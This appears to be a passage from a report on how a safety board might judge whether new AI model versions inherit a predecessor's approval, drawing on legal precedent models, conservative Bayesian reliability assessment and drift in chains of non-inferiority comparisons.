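The result model leaves out the reasons for a decision, as System D shows. Courts explain their decisions, and lawyers distinguish the reasoning that decided a case from remarks the judge made in passing. Horty's reason model, also from 2011, records each case's rule as well as its facts and outcome. The rule is the set of favourable factors that the decision-maker considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. The decision then ranks any set containing those factors above any set of opposing factors from that case. A later decision must not make the record inconsistent by ranking the same two sets in the opposite order.

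Suppose the board wrote, when it accepted A, that the lack of network access (F1) was enough to outweigh the high hacking score (R1). The board thereby ranked {F1} above {R1}. D has only those two factors, so the board could reject it only because of R1, which would rank {R1} above {F1}. To stay consistent, the board has to accept D, even though D has no misuse classifier.

If the board had instead named both safeguards as its reason for accepting A, it would have committed itself only to the view that F1 and F2 together outweigh R1, and it could decide D either way. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as this special case of the reason model, where the rule includes every favourable factor.

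A short explanation in an approval letter can commit a board to more than its members intended. A board should name a single safeguard as sufficient only if it has evidence about that safeguard on its own, such as acceptable results from tests with the classifier switched off. Without such a test, naming every safeguard is the cautious choice.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons in a precedent matter more than its facts. *What About the Precedent* (2021) used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to compare two old views, that a precedent's force lies in the judges' reasoning and that it lies in the facts. The study trained a language model on either the reasoning or the facts of the cited cases and measured how much information that part shared with the outcome of the new case. The reasoning shared 0.38 nats (a unit of information) and the facts 0.18. The result covers one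 court and reflects how well the texts predict outcomes, which may differ from what influenced the judges. Still, it gives a board a reason to record why it accepted a system as well as what the system was like.

Precedents under the result model also rarely settle new cases. CATO has 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. Almost any new case will differ from every precedent by at least one factor, so a lawyer can nearly always distinguish them all. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) proposes deciding one legal issue at a time, using only the factors that bear on that issue, and finds that this needs fewer than 150 precedents. A safety board can do the same by keeping a separate record for each hazard.

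### Scores and other quantities

Most safety evidence comes in degrees. Horty later extended the result model to dimensions, which can represent differences of degree. In the extended model, a precedent dictates the outcome of a new case if the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension.

Prakken illustrates the extension with the question of whether a taxpayer who went abroad has changed fiscal domicile. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour a change. In the precedent, the taxpayer was away for 30 months and earned 60% abroad, and the court found a change. A new taxpayer was away for 24 months and earned 75% abroad. Under the result model, the new court may decide either way, because the new taxpayer's stay was shorter. If the earlier court had ruled that 12 months are enough for someone who earns at least 60% abroad, a reason model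 that includes such thresholds would require the new court to find a change.

The result model therefore makes no allowance for small shortfalls. If system A solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises and was accepted, the board must accept an otherwise identical successor that solves 38%, but is free to accept or reject one that solves 41%. The same system can score a point or two higher or lower on a second run, so a board that followed the rule literally would sometimes be deciding by luck. The non-inferiority test handles this better because it tolerates a small shortfall and allows for chance. A board can also write a threshold into its reasons, such as "any score up to 50% is acceptable without network access", provided that it has evidence for the whole range.

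Legal theorists disagree about how a reason model should treat dimensions. Horty's first attempt gave the same answers as the result model, and he revised it in *Modifying the reason model*. Adam Rigoni assigns each dimension a switching point, where its values stop favouring one side and begin to favour the other. In Prakken's formal version of the tax example, a stay of 18 months or more favours a change of domicile, a stay of six months or less counts against it, and anything between favours neither side. Prakken objects that such points are hard to fix in general, because which side a value favours often depends on the rest of the case. He proposes a model that needs only the direction of each dimension, for instance that a longer stay always gives more support for a change.

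The simpler model has a drawback, which Prakken admits. Suppose the court with the 30-month taxpayer gave "at least 12 months abroad" as its whole rule. A new taxpayer with 24 months and only 50% of income earned abroad is weaker on both dimensions, yet the court must find a change, because the rule did not include income. If a safety board used the same model, every dimension that the approval letter omitted would be irrelevant to later systems. If the letter for A covered only network access and hacking scores, the board would have to accept a successor whose classifier missed twice as many attacks. Rigoni's switching points would let the board treat a poor classifier as a reason to distinguish, if somebody had already set the miss rate at which a classifier counts as poor.

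### How often a fortiori reasoning fits the data

These models are theories about how decisions ought to fit together. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested how far datasets follow the result model. They treated each row of a dataset as a decided case, with the columns as dimensions and the label as the outcome. They set the direction of each dimension from its coefficient in a logistic regression. For instance, if people with more previous offences reoffended more often, a higher number of previous offences favoured the outcome "reoffends".

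They counted a case as inconsistent if another case, by a fortiori reasoning, required the opposite outcome. They also counted landmarks, the cases whose outcome no other case in the dataset requires.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Telephone customers who left | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
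| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit for hospital visits | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
| Reoffending, actual outcomes | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, labels from a rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |

Most of these datasets are at least partly artificial. Only the reoffending data clearly record what happened to real people, in this case whether each person was jailed for a new offence within two years. The data come from the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. Just 8.1% of the cases in this dataset are consistent.

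A few surprising cases cause most of the conflicts between precedents and actual outcomes. One is a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did reoffend. Nearly everyone else in the data was younger, had more offences or was otherwise at higher apparent risk, so her case requires the outcome "reoffends" for nearly 5,000 people, of whom more than 2,200 did not reoffend. Similarly, the case of a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend requires the outcome "does not reoffend" for many people who did.

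Van Woerkom and colleagues then kept only age and previous offences, and replaced each actual outcome with the prediction of a simple rule, which flags very young people and people with more than three previous offences. Consistency rose to 100%. This was almost guaranteed, because the rule always treats youth and previous offences as signs of higher risk. A judge who rates people's risk can follow earlier ratings, but recidivism "does not respect precedence", as the researchers put it, since one person's reoffending sets no precedent for what the next person does.

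Accidents are more like reoffending than like ratings. Age and previous offences can still be useful for judging risk, despite the 8.1% figure. Suppose that one group reoffends 30% of the time and another 60%. The second group is at higher risk, but in many pairs the person from the first group will reoffend and the person from the second won't. A fortiori reasoning can therefore hold for risks and fail badly for single outcomes. Five months without known harm from an AI model is a single outcome, so even a successor with better safeguards on every count could cause harm in its first week.

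A high consistency figure in the table can also mean little, because cases that can rarely be compared will rarely contradict each other. In the data on telephone customers, 6,009 of the 7,010 cases (about 86%) are landmarks, meaning that no other customer's record requires their outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer logistic regression to simple correlation partly because it raised consistency on this dataset from 59.2% to 95.6%, but it also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009.

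The model fails on the welfare data for a different reason. The data concern an imaginary benefit that pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so greater distance can count for or against a claim. In a version reduced to distance, type of patient, age and sex, one bad precedent contradicted every case of one outcome. After the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex and relabelled the data to match, consistency rose to 100% on 96,348 cases. The model works when each factor always favours the same outcome, regardless of the other facts of the case.

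### Use in machine decisions

The Dutch national police use a fortiori reasoning in a human-in-the-loop decision-support system that classifies web shops. The result model suits such a system well because it can leave a case open for an analyst when no past decision settles a new shop's status.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022) used the same theory to explain the output of opaque machine-learning programs, by citing training examples as precedents for a prediction and pointing out how they differ from the case at hand. Such an explanation shows which examples support a prediction, but not necessarily how the program arrived at it. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, use decision trees to learn from data which differences between cases are relevant, instead of listing them by hand. This requires many decided cases, which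 a board that approves a few AI models a year would not have.

None of this work deals with accepting a new system as safe. The closest thing to a test is the reoffending data, on which the models did worst.

### From judges to safety boards

According to *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), later courts have to treat an earlier decision as correct, even though it was only a judgement on the balance of reasons in one case. Courts can work like this because a ruling partly creates the legal facts it announces. Once a court has held that the plaintiff wins, the defendant owes the money, even if the judge weighed the factors badly. By contrast, a safety board's approval doesn't make a system safe. If the board was wrong to accept version A, then A helps attackers today, and the similar version B very probably does too.

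A board can still use the result model to check its own decisions. If it wants to reject B after accepting A, then under the model it should look for a risk it has not listed or a mistake in accepting A. Past rejections are safer to follow than past acceptances. If the board wrongly rejected C, following that precedent keeps some safe products off the market, and their developers have good reason to complain. If it wrongly accepted A, following that precedent lets other dangerous products into use, and it may be a long time before anyone complains.

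The models also assume that the list of factors is complete. In the example, log review makes B safer than A by definition. In practice, the logging service might have to send its records to an outside server, giving B a network connection that A never had. The list would still be F1, F2 and F3 against R1, and the result model would still require acceptance. The mistake is treating the safeguards as independent, an assumption that *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* concedes may be wrong even for trade secrets. Van Woerkom and colleagues cite an example from Prakken and Giovanni Sartor in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go.

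A factor may also be missing because nobody looked for it. Prakken shows that the result model treats a case in which the plaintiff disclosed nothing the same as a case with no information about disclosures. In a trade secret dispute, the other side would usually bring up a damaging fact, but a safety board often has only the developer's file. If nobody tested how system B behaves in long sessions, R2 is absent from B's list just as it is absent from A's, and the lack of testing helps B pass. The board can fix this by listing "not tested for long autonomous runs" as a separate risk factor.

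The models also contain no probabilities. Suppose the board estimates that A has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a serious attack, and its limit is 1 in 5,000. Long autonomous runs might make C's risk 1% higher than A's, which is well inside the limit, or ten times A's, which is five times the limit. The model represents both possibilities with the same entry, R2. It also leaves out the board's confidence in its estimate for A, so an acceptance after three months of testing constrains later decisions exactly as much as one the board made in an afternoon.

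In these models, if A requires the board to accept B, and B requires it to accept a further version, then A alone requires it to accept that version. For this reason van Woerkom and colleagues can discard every case except the landmarks without changing what the record requires. However long such a chain grows, the last version has lost none of A's listed safeguards and gained no listed risk. A board that follows the result model moves away from A only when it accepts a system that it was free to reject, like C. If it marked each of those decisions in its records, reviewers would know how many judgement calls separate the current version from A, although unlisted changes can still build up at every step.

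### Overruling a decision and withdrawing a baseline

Courts can avoid following a bad precedent by distinguishing it, which leaves the decision standing but limits its reach, or by overruling it, which ends its authority. Overruling usually takes a higher court or the same court on reconsideration. Judges may also disregard a decision made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a statute or precedent that should have bound the earlier court. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formally models overruled and *per incuriam* decisions as exceptions to binding force. It also covers contradictory records, in which two precedents require opposite outcomes for the same new case.

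After a safety board tightens its standards, an old acceptance and a recent rejection could both apply to the next system. A court would resolve such a conflict by looking at which decision came from the higher court or came later. The board should ask which decision had better evidence behind it and, if it can't tell, assess the new system from scratch.

Withdrawing a baseline resembles overruling a precedent, but it also calls past decisions into question. When a court overrules a precedent, the judgment in the old case normally stands, so a defendant who paid damages ten years ago does not get the money back. When an engineer finds that a baseline was unsafe, the old approvals are the urgent problem, because customers are still using the systems that the board accepted on the baseline's evidence.

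How much of the old evidence remains useful depends on why the reference model was withdrawn. If the developer retired it simply because it was expensive to run, the old test results are as informative as before. If testers discover that a set of exercises was too easy to reveal dangerous skills, the acceptance was close to *per incuriam*, and every result from that set needs to be reviewed. If A turns out to be dangerous only in long sessions, the board can distinguish it instead and keep it as a precedent for products that limit session length.

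Suppose the board accepted B only because A required it, and then strikes A from the record. In the formal models, B remains a decided case, so the board must still accept every system at least as good as B, even though nobody assessed B on its own evidence. To avoid this, the board has to record for each acceptance whether it examined the system itself or followed a precedent, and which one. When it withdraws A, it can then reopen B, and D as well if it accepted D because of what it wrote about A. It can keep its decision on C if its members examined C themselves without using A's test results.

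## Probability models of inherited reliability

A safety board that records the baseline for each approval may still not know how much to trust those approvals. Reliability engineers try to quantify that trust. They start with how long a system has run without failing and ask how much of that record applies to a new version.

### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose a controller has run for 100,000 hours without a failure. If it fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it survives T hours is e^(−λT). Engineers then find the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

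e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

After 100,000 hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than about 3 times per 100,000 hours, or once in 33,000 hours. In general, a failure-free record supports a claimed average time between failures only about a third as long as the record.

Some systems, such as the software that shuts down a reactor, act only when called on, so engineers count demands instead of hours. If p is the probability of failure on a demand, the chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) use this formula as their benchmark in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. By this formula, it takes about 46,000 failure-free demands to claim with 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000.

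Both formulas assume that the system and its use stay the same and that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Independence is a poor assumption for a chat assistant, because users copy each other's prompts and one successful attack leads to many more.

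A service record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. In the mailing-list post *What do we know about software reliability?*, Ladkin (2020) recalls a debate over whether operating history and statistical testing are the same kind of evidence. One expert in the theory insisted they were, but three others, who also had experience evaluating operating history, disagreed. One likely difference is that testers check every output, while nobody checks most of what a chat assistant writes.

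Taken strictly, the formulas count only the hours since the last change. A new controller with 1,000 clean hours supports only a claim of at most 3 failures per 1,000 hours, a hundred times weaker than its predecessor's. Some certification rules are nearly as strict, accepting a service record only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

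New aircraft types face a similar shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports that the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. The paper argues that regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failures then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. A company could similarly release an AI model to a small share of its users first, but if it replaced the model every five months, no version would complete a six-month first stage.

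### Adding up the doubts

Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old controller's failure rate is under the limit of 3 per 100,000 hours, and 90% sure that the new controller is no worse than the old one. If the new controller exceeds the limit, then either the old one exceeds it too or the new one is worse than the old. The engineers give these possibilities 5% and 10%, so the chance that at least one of them is true is at most 15%. They should therefore be at least 85% sure that the new controller is under the limit. With X for each controller's failure rate and L for the limit:

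P(X_new ≤ L) ≥ P(X_old ≤ L) + P(X_new ≤ X_old) − 1 = 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

This holds however the two beliefs depend on each other. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.90 gives almost the same answer, 85.5%, but is justified only if the beliefs are independent. They probably aren't. A bad old system is easy to match, so the two doubts will seldom both be true, and when they don't overlap at all the total doubt is the full 15%. (Each further replacement would subtract its own doubt in turn.)

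95% statistical confidence is not the same as a 95% belief, although the two agree for someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely. The 90% also has to be what the engineers believe after seeing the old controller's clean record, because a better old system is harder to match.

The bound doesn't limit how bad the new system might be in the remaining 15%. Littlewood and colleagues work out a similar case in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the new system's expected probability of failure is 11%, because the beliefs don't rule out a system that always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. Even a short series of new tests is therefore very useful, because it catches a badly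 broken system.

### How conservative Bayesian inference works

The engineers next need to combine the 85% with test results from the new controller. Bayes' rule does this, but it needs a prior, meaning a probability for every failure rate the controller might have. Nobody can justify such a complete set of beliefs. One alternative, used in the nuclear industry, treats old and new systems as random draws from one family and uses the old ones to estimate what the family is like. Littlewood and colleagues object that this requires even more beliefs, and that it is hard to show two pieces of software belong to the same family.

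Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, took a different route, which became known as conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then use whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst answer. For the new controller, the steps would be:

1. State the belief. The engineers are 85% sure that the failure rate is at most 3 per 100,000 hours, and claim nothing else.
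2. State the goal. They want to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 3 per 10,000 hours, a limit ten times looser.
3. Find the worst prior. Here it contains only two possibilities. There is an 85% chance that the rate is exactly 3 per 100,000 hours, and a 15% chance that it is just over 3 per 10,000. The good possibility is as bad as the stated belief allows, and the bad one is as hard as possible to detect.
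4. Update on the new tests. After T clean hours, the odds on the good possibility have grown by a factor of e^(0.00027T).

The odds that the new controller meets the required limit start at 85 to 15 and have to reach 95 to 5, a factor of about 3.4, which takes about 4,500 failure-free hours. Without the old controller's evidence, the 3/T rule would require 10,000 hours, so reusing that evidence cuts the testing by about half. But if the engineers insisted on the original limit of 3 per 100,000 hours, the worst-case prior would put the remaining 15% of the probability just above that limit, and no amount of failure-free running would raise their confidence above 85%.

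*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the worst prior for one question can give optimistic results for another. A developer who says that an assessment used "pessimistic assumptions" should therefore be able to say which claim those assumptions are pessimistic about.

### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an apparently cautious way of predicting a new system's reliability can give optimistic results. In this method, engineers who are certain that the new system is no worse than the old one take their full probability distribution for how often the old one fails, use it as the prior for the new system, and update it on new tests.

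Suppose the old system fails on either 1 demand in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and the engineers consider both equally likely. If they use this as the prior for the new system, its expected probability of failure is about 1 in 20. Then the new system passes 50 tests. A system that failed on 1 demand in 10 would pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time, so the engineers can nearly rule out that failure rate, and the expected probability of failure falls to about 1 in 1,600.

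Suppose the developers improved the bad case, so that if the old system fails on 1 demand in 10, the new one fails on 1 in 50. The new system is still certainly no worse than the old, and its expected probability of failure before testing is only 1 in 100. But a system that fails on 1 demand in 50 has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests, so the bad case remains quite possible even after the new system passes them. The expected probability of failure is then about 1 in 180. Engineers who reused the old distribution would have underestimated it by a factor of nine.

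A short run of tests without failures is strong evidence against a terrible system but weak evidence against a mediocre one, and an improvement may turn a terrible system into a mediocre one. Anyone who reuses the old system's probability distribution for the new one assumes that if the new system is bad, it is as bad as a bad version of the old one, so the tests would have caught it.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst case for an old system whose probability of failure averages 1 in 1,000. The table's middle column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule with the old system's distribution as the prior, and the right-hand column shows their worst case when the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one.

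| Clean demands on the new system | Expected failure probability, old distribution as prior | Expected failure probability, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

Before any testing, the shortcut is as conservative as it looks. Once testing begins, an error appears and grows with the evidence, reaching a factor of three after 100,000 demands without a failure.

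The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose version 3 sometimes gave out attack code when users asked for it bluntly, and further training produced version 3.1, which lacks that weakness but still has a subtler one that only a few unusual phrasings bring out. Version 3.1 is safer, but a clean result on the same test prompts is less reassuring than it would have been for version 3, because the prompts miss the kind of failure that remains.

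The worst-case result can also be too pessimistic to be useful. If the assessors say only that they are fairly sure the old system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, no number of failure-free tests can bring the new system's worst-case average failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessors also give some probability to the old system having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a small reactor shutdown program, but not for a large AI model that testers have already seen fail.

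### When a better old record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car whose maker wants to be 95% sure that the car has fewer than 1 fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. The maker's engineers are already 90% sure that the car meets a target 100 times stricter. Given that belief, the conservative method requires 75.5 million miles without a fatality.

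Suppose an older version has its own fatality-free record and the engineers are 95% sure the new version is no worse. If the old record is short, the method requires more than 75.5 million miles from the new version. A longer old record reduces this requirement, but confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has about half a billion fatality-free miles. Each further fatality-free mile by the old version then lowers that confidence.

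This happens because the worst prior assumes that if the new version is worse, which has a 5% chance, then the old one is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. A long clean record makes it more likely that the old version is nearly perfect, so it also makes this combination more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior, but nothing the engineers have said rules it out.

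Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem by requiring a stronger belief. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, the engineers must be, say, 93% sure that the new version is no worse. They could believe this if the new version were the old one plus an independent safety monitor. Knowing that the company's new development process usually produces better systems than its old one isn't enough, because the old version might be an unusually good product of the old process.

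With this stronger belief, more clean miles by the old version always increase confidence that the new version meets the requirement. But if the new version has not yet driven, that confidence approaches 93% and never exceeds it, because the old record can't make engineers more confident in the new version than they are in the change itself. To reach 95%, the new version still has to drive about 36 million clean miles.

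### Where belief in "no worse" comes from

Practitioners may believe that a new version is "no worse" than the old one, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which they had expressed that belief as a number. Littlewood and colleagues think this could be done in some cases. The belief can rest on an analysis of the change, on regression tests or on the developer's record.

Analysis supports the argument most strongly when every input that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail. Adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system has this effect, as long as the monitor can only trigger the safe action. The new system is then no worse for any pattern of use, and the engineers don't need to know which inputs cause failures or how common they are. Some doubt remains because a new part can introduce a design fault. Littlewood and colleagues point out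 that a replacement component may meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs from it.

Regression tests, which rerun old tests on the new version, are informative mainly where the two versions' results differ. If a new version passes 20 of 1,000 tasks that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one passed, it scores one percentage point higher. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this favourable about 5% of the time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) derives a lower limit on the true gain from these counts. Such a limit can be far below the measured gain. *SGM* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.35 percentage points in image recognition over 25 paired runs, but a method that assumes little about the data gave a lower limit of −79.66 points.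 Regression tests are also nearly useless for detecting rare harms. By the 3/T rule, a new version that passes all of 1,000 tests could still fail 3 times in 1,000.

A developer can also count how often its past changes made things worse. If none of 29 similar updates did, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such updates are harmful. But the count leaves out any harm the developer didn't notice, and an update that doubled the rate of a very rare accident would probably be recorded as a success. Other companies' figures may not help either. Shape of Code's blog post *Good enough reliability models* (2024) says that researchers have looked since the early 1970s for a general model of how often faults appear in software, and that good enough models are still an unknown.

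Bug fixes can add faults, because a programmer who corrects one line may not know which other parts of the program depend on its old behaviour. A fix can at most remove the failures that the bug was causing, but a new fault can cause many more. Suppose a system fails on 2 demands in a million, and a fix removes half of those failures. If the fix also adds a fault that affects 1 demand in 10,000, the new system fails about 50 times as often as the old one. Martyn (2020), in another mailing-list post, describes seeing repeated fixes gradually damage the structure of major software systems until the density of faults rose.

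Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor who knows only that fixes succeed more often than they do harm could cautiously set their confidence that the new version is no worse at 50%. In the controller example, the engineers would then be just 45% sure that the new version is under the limit.

### Changes in use and in attackers

Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics covers an unchanged system that moves to a new environment, if the assessor has some confidence that the new environment is no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the mathematics to a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer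 is no harder. They estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios are then worth about 120 clean summer ones. The figures are illustrative, and the 90% is a judgement that doesn't follow from the 14% and 9%.

The reason for expecting summer to be easier is that a system's overall probability of failure is a weighted average,

p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …,

where tᵢ is how often situation i occurs and qᵢ is how often the system fails in it. If summer has fewer of the situations with high q and every q stays the same, p falls. But summer might also bring crowds of cyclists, whom the car seldom met in winter. The winter record contains little information about that q, and the assessors may not have listed it.

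Attackers can deliberately change how often each type of request occurs. Suppose that 1 request in 10 million happens to use a phrasing that defeats version 3's refusals. Someone finds the phrasing and posts it online, and soon 1 request in 10,000 uses it. The failure rate from that phrasing is now 1,000 times higher, although the model has not changed. The five months of clean operation before the post are poor evidence about the next five months, even for version 3 itself. Martyn makes the same point about ordinary software, whose failure rates rise as people discover, share and exploit its vulnerabilities.

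An average improvement does not protect against attackers. If version 3.1 fails on half as many phrasings as version 3, attackers will use the ones that still work. The argument from failing inputs is still valid, because if every input that defeats the new version also defeated the old one, an attacker gains nothing from the change. The company can't make that argument for version 3.1, because post-training may have made it comply with phrasings that version 3 refused, and the terminal makes new harms possible.

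## Cumulative drift in chains of comparisons

Suppose the safety board accepts version 3.1 anyway. Five months later the company compares version 3.2 with version 3.1, then version 3.3 with version 3.2, and so on up to version 3.10. The company is using a rolling baseline, comparing each version only with the one just before it. With a fixed baseline, it would compare every release with version 3, which is still the last version it fully assessed. On a rolling baseline, each step can look small while the total difference, called cumulative drift, grows large.

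### Why "similar enough" does not carry along a chain

If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. "At least as safe as" also carries through a chain of comparisons, as does the a fortiori rule in Horty's result model, but "similar enough" does not, because the small differences allowed at each step can add up.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce formalized this idea in 1956 as a semiorder. Each option x has a number u(x), and there is a threshold δ. A person prefers x to y only if u(x) is greater than u(y) + δ, and is indifferent if the two numbers lie within δ of each other. The usual example is a person who is indifferent between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, and between 8 and 9, but prefers 9 to 7.

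Small losses can add up when a safety board compares each version only with the one before it. If the board tolerates a loss of 2 points, version 3.1 may score 2 points below version 3, and version 3.2 may score 2 points below version 3.1. Both pass, although version 3.2 is now 4 points below version 3. Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't solve the problem, because tests can miss small declines. If scores vary by 2 points from run to run, the board can miss a true decline of 1 point, and ten such declines add up to 10 points.

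The sorites paradox shows the problem with this kind of reasoning. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else. But anyone who accepts both claims and applies the second often enough must call a single grain a heap. Similarly, if the board treats "if a model is acceptable, then a model 2 points worse is acceptable" as a general rule, it will eventually accept a model however bad it is.

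Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the paradox of the heap, partly because "heap" has no agreed boundary. A board can set a boundary, for example by refusing to approve any model that complies with more than 5% of harmful requests. A model at 4.9% would then pass and one at 5.1% would fail, although no user could tell them apart. The developer of the second model will call this arbitrary, with some justification, but without a limit the board has no point at which to stop the chain of comparisons.

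A chain can also drift while every score stays the same, if successive versions resemble each other in different ways. Suppose version 3.2 keeps the weights of version 3.1 and adds a web browser, and version 3.3 keeps the tools of version 3.2 but has new weights from a fresh pre-training run. Each release shares a lot with the one before it, but version 3.3 has neither the same weights nor the same set of tools as version 3.1. Medical devices that regulators clear by comparison with earlier devices can drift in this way, and Boeing developed the 737 family through decades of changes to one certified type.

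### Two calculations

Suppose version 3 scores 95 out of 100 on a test of refusals, and each release may score up to 2 points below its baseline. With a rolling baseline, where each release is compared with the previous one, the score could fall 20 points over ten releases, leaving version 3.10 at 75. With a baseline fixed at version 3, no release may score below 93. Proportional tolerances compound, so if each version may cause 10% more accidents than the last, the tenth successor may cause about 2.6 times as many as the original.

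Few real chains would lose the full 20 points. If each release moved the score by a random amount between −2 and +2, gains would cancel most of the losses, and the total change after ten releases would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Roughly three chains in ten would still end more than 2 points below version 3. A small, steady bias is more dangerous, because an average loss of half a point per release is too small for most tests to detect but adds up to 5 points over ten releases.

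The chance that a worse version passes also depends on the type of comparison. Statisticians usually design a non-inferiority test so that a product that is worse by the full tolerance passes only 2.5% of the time. The company in the example only checks that the scores are close. If it accepts any measured loss of up to 2 points, a version that is truly 2 points worse will pass about half the time.

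The second calculation concerns belief. As before, engineers are 95% sure that the first system's failure rate is under the limit. At every step they are 90% sure that the successor is no worse than its predecessor. Each step adds 10 points of doubt, so after n steps the belief they are guaranteed is

0.95 − 0.10n.

If the doubts are independent, the belief is 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Successor | Loss allowed, rolling baseline | Loss allowed, fixed baseline | Guaranteed belief | Belief if doubts are independent |
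|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 points | 2 points | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 3rd | 6 points | 2 points | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 5th | 10 points | 2 points | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 9th | 18 points | 2 points | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 10th | 20 points | 2 points | 0 | 0.33 |

Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the first system is within the limit and 90% sure of each step from one version to the next. By the tenth successor, their doubts add up to 105%, so they could be certain that this system exceeds the limit without contradicting any of these estimates. To guarantee at least 85% confidence in the tenth successor, they would have to be 99% sure of each step.

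The 0.33 is the chance that the first system was good and that all ten steps held. The tenth successor could be safe even if one step failed, because a version can be slightly worse than its predecessor and still be well under the limit. Its chance of being safe is therefore probably higher than 0.33, but the chain of comparisons doesn't show how much higher.

The doubts may also overlap, for example if the engineers doubt every step because their regression tests may be unable to detect the harm. If all ten doubts are the same doubt, the guaranteed belief stays at 0.85 along the whole chain. But the engineers would have to argue that the doubts are the same, and if the tests can't detect the harm, all ten comparisons are worthless.

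A direct comparison with version 3 involves only one step. The comparison gets harder as the versions diverge, so the engineers might be only 70% sure that the tenth successor is no worse. That would still guarantee a belief of 0.65, far more than the chain guarantees.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug regulators have worried about this problem for decades. When a drug is known to prevent deaths, doctors can't ethically give a placebo to half the patients in a trial. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the existing one, called the active control, and try to show that it is not much worse. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) describes how this can lead to biocreep, in which a slightly inferior drug becomes the control for the next generation of trials, and so on, until the controls are no better than a placebo.

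The tolerance in such trials is often a share of the old drug's advantage over a placebo, and the new drug is commonly required to keep at least half of that advantage. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, the third successor may keep only an eighth of the original benefit.

A former rule at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have made drift accelerate. For drugs against infections, the FDA used to consider a tolerance of 10 points when cure rates were above 90%, 15 points when they were between 80% and 90%, and 20 points when they were 80% or lower. Under this rule, a drug that cures 92% of patients could be followed by one that cures 82%, then one that cures 67%, then one that cures 47%. The FDA dropped the rule and moved towards 10 points for everything, which D'Agostino and colleagues attribute to its concern about biocreep. The stricter tolerance requires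 larger trials. With cure rates of 70%, cutting the tolerance from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients in a trial from about 400 to about 900, and researchers may be unable to find that many people with a rare infection.

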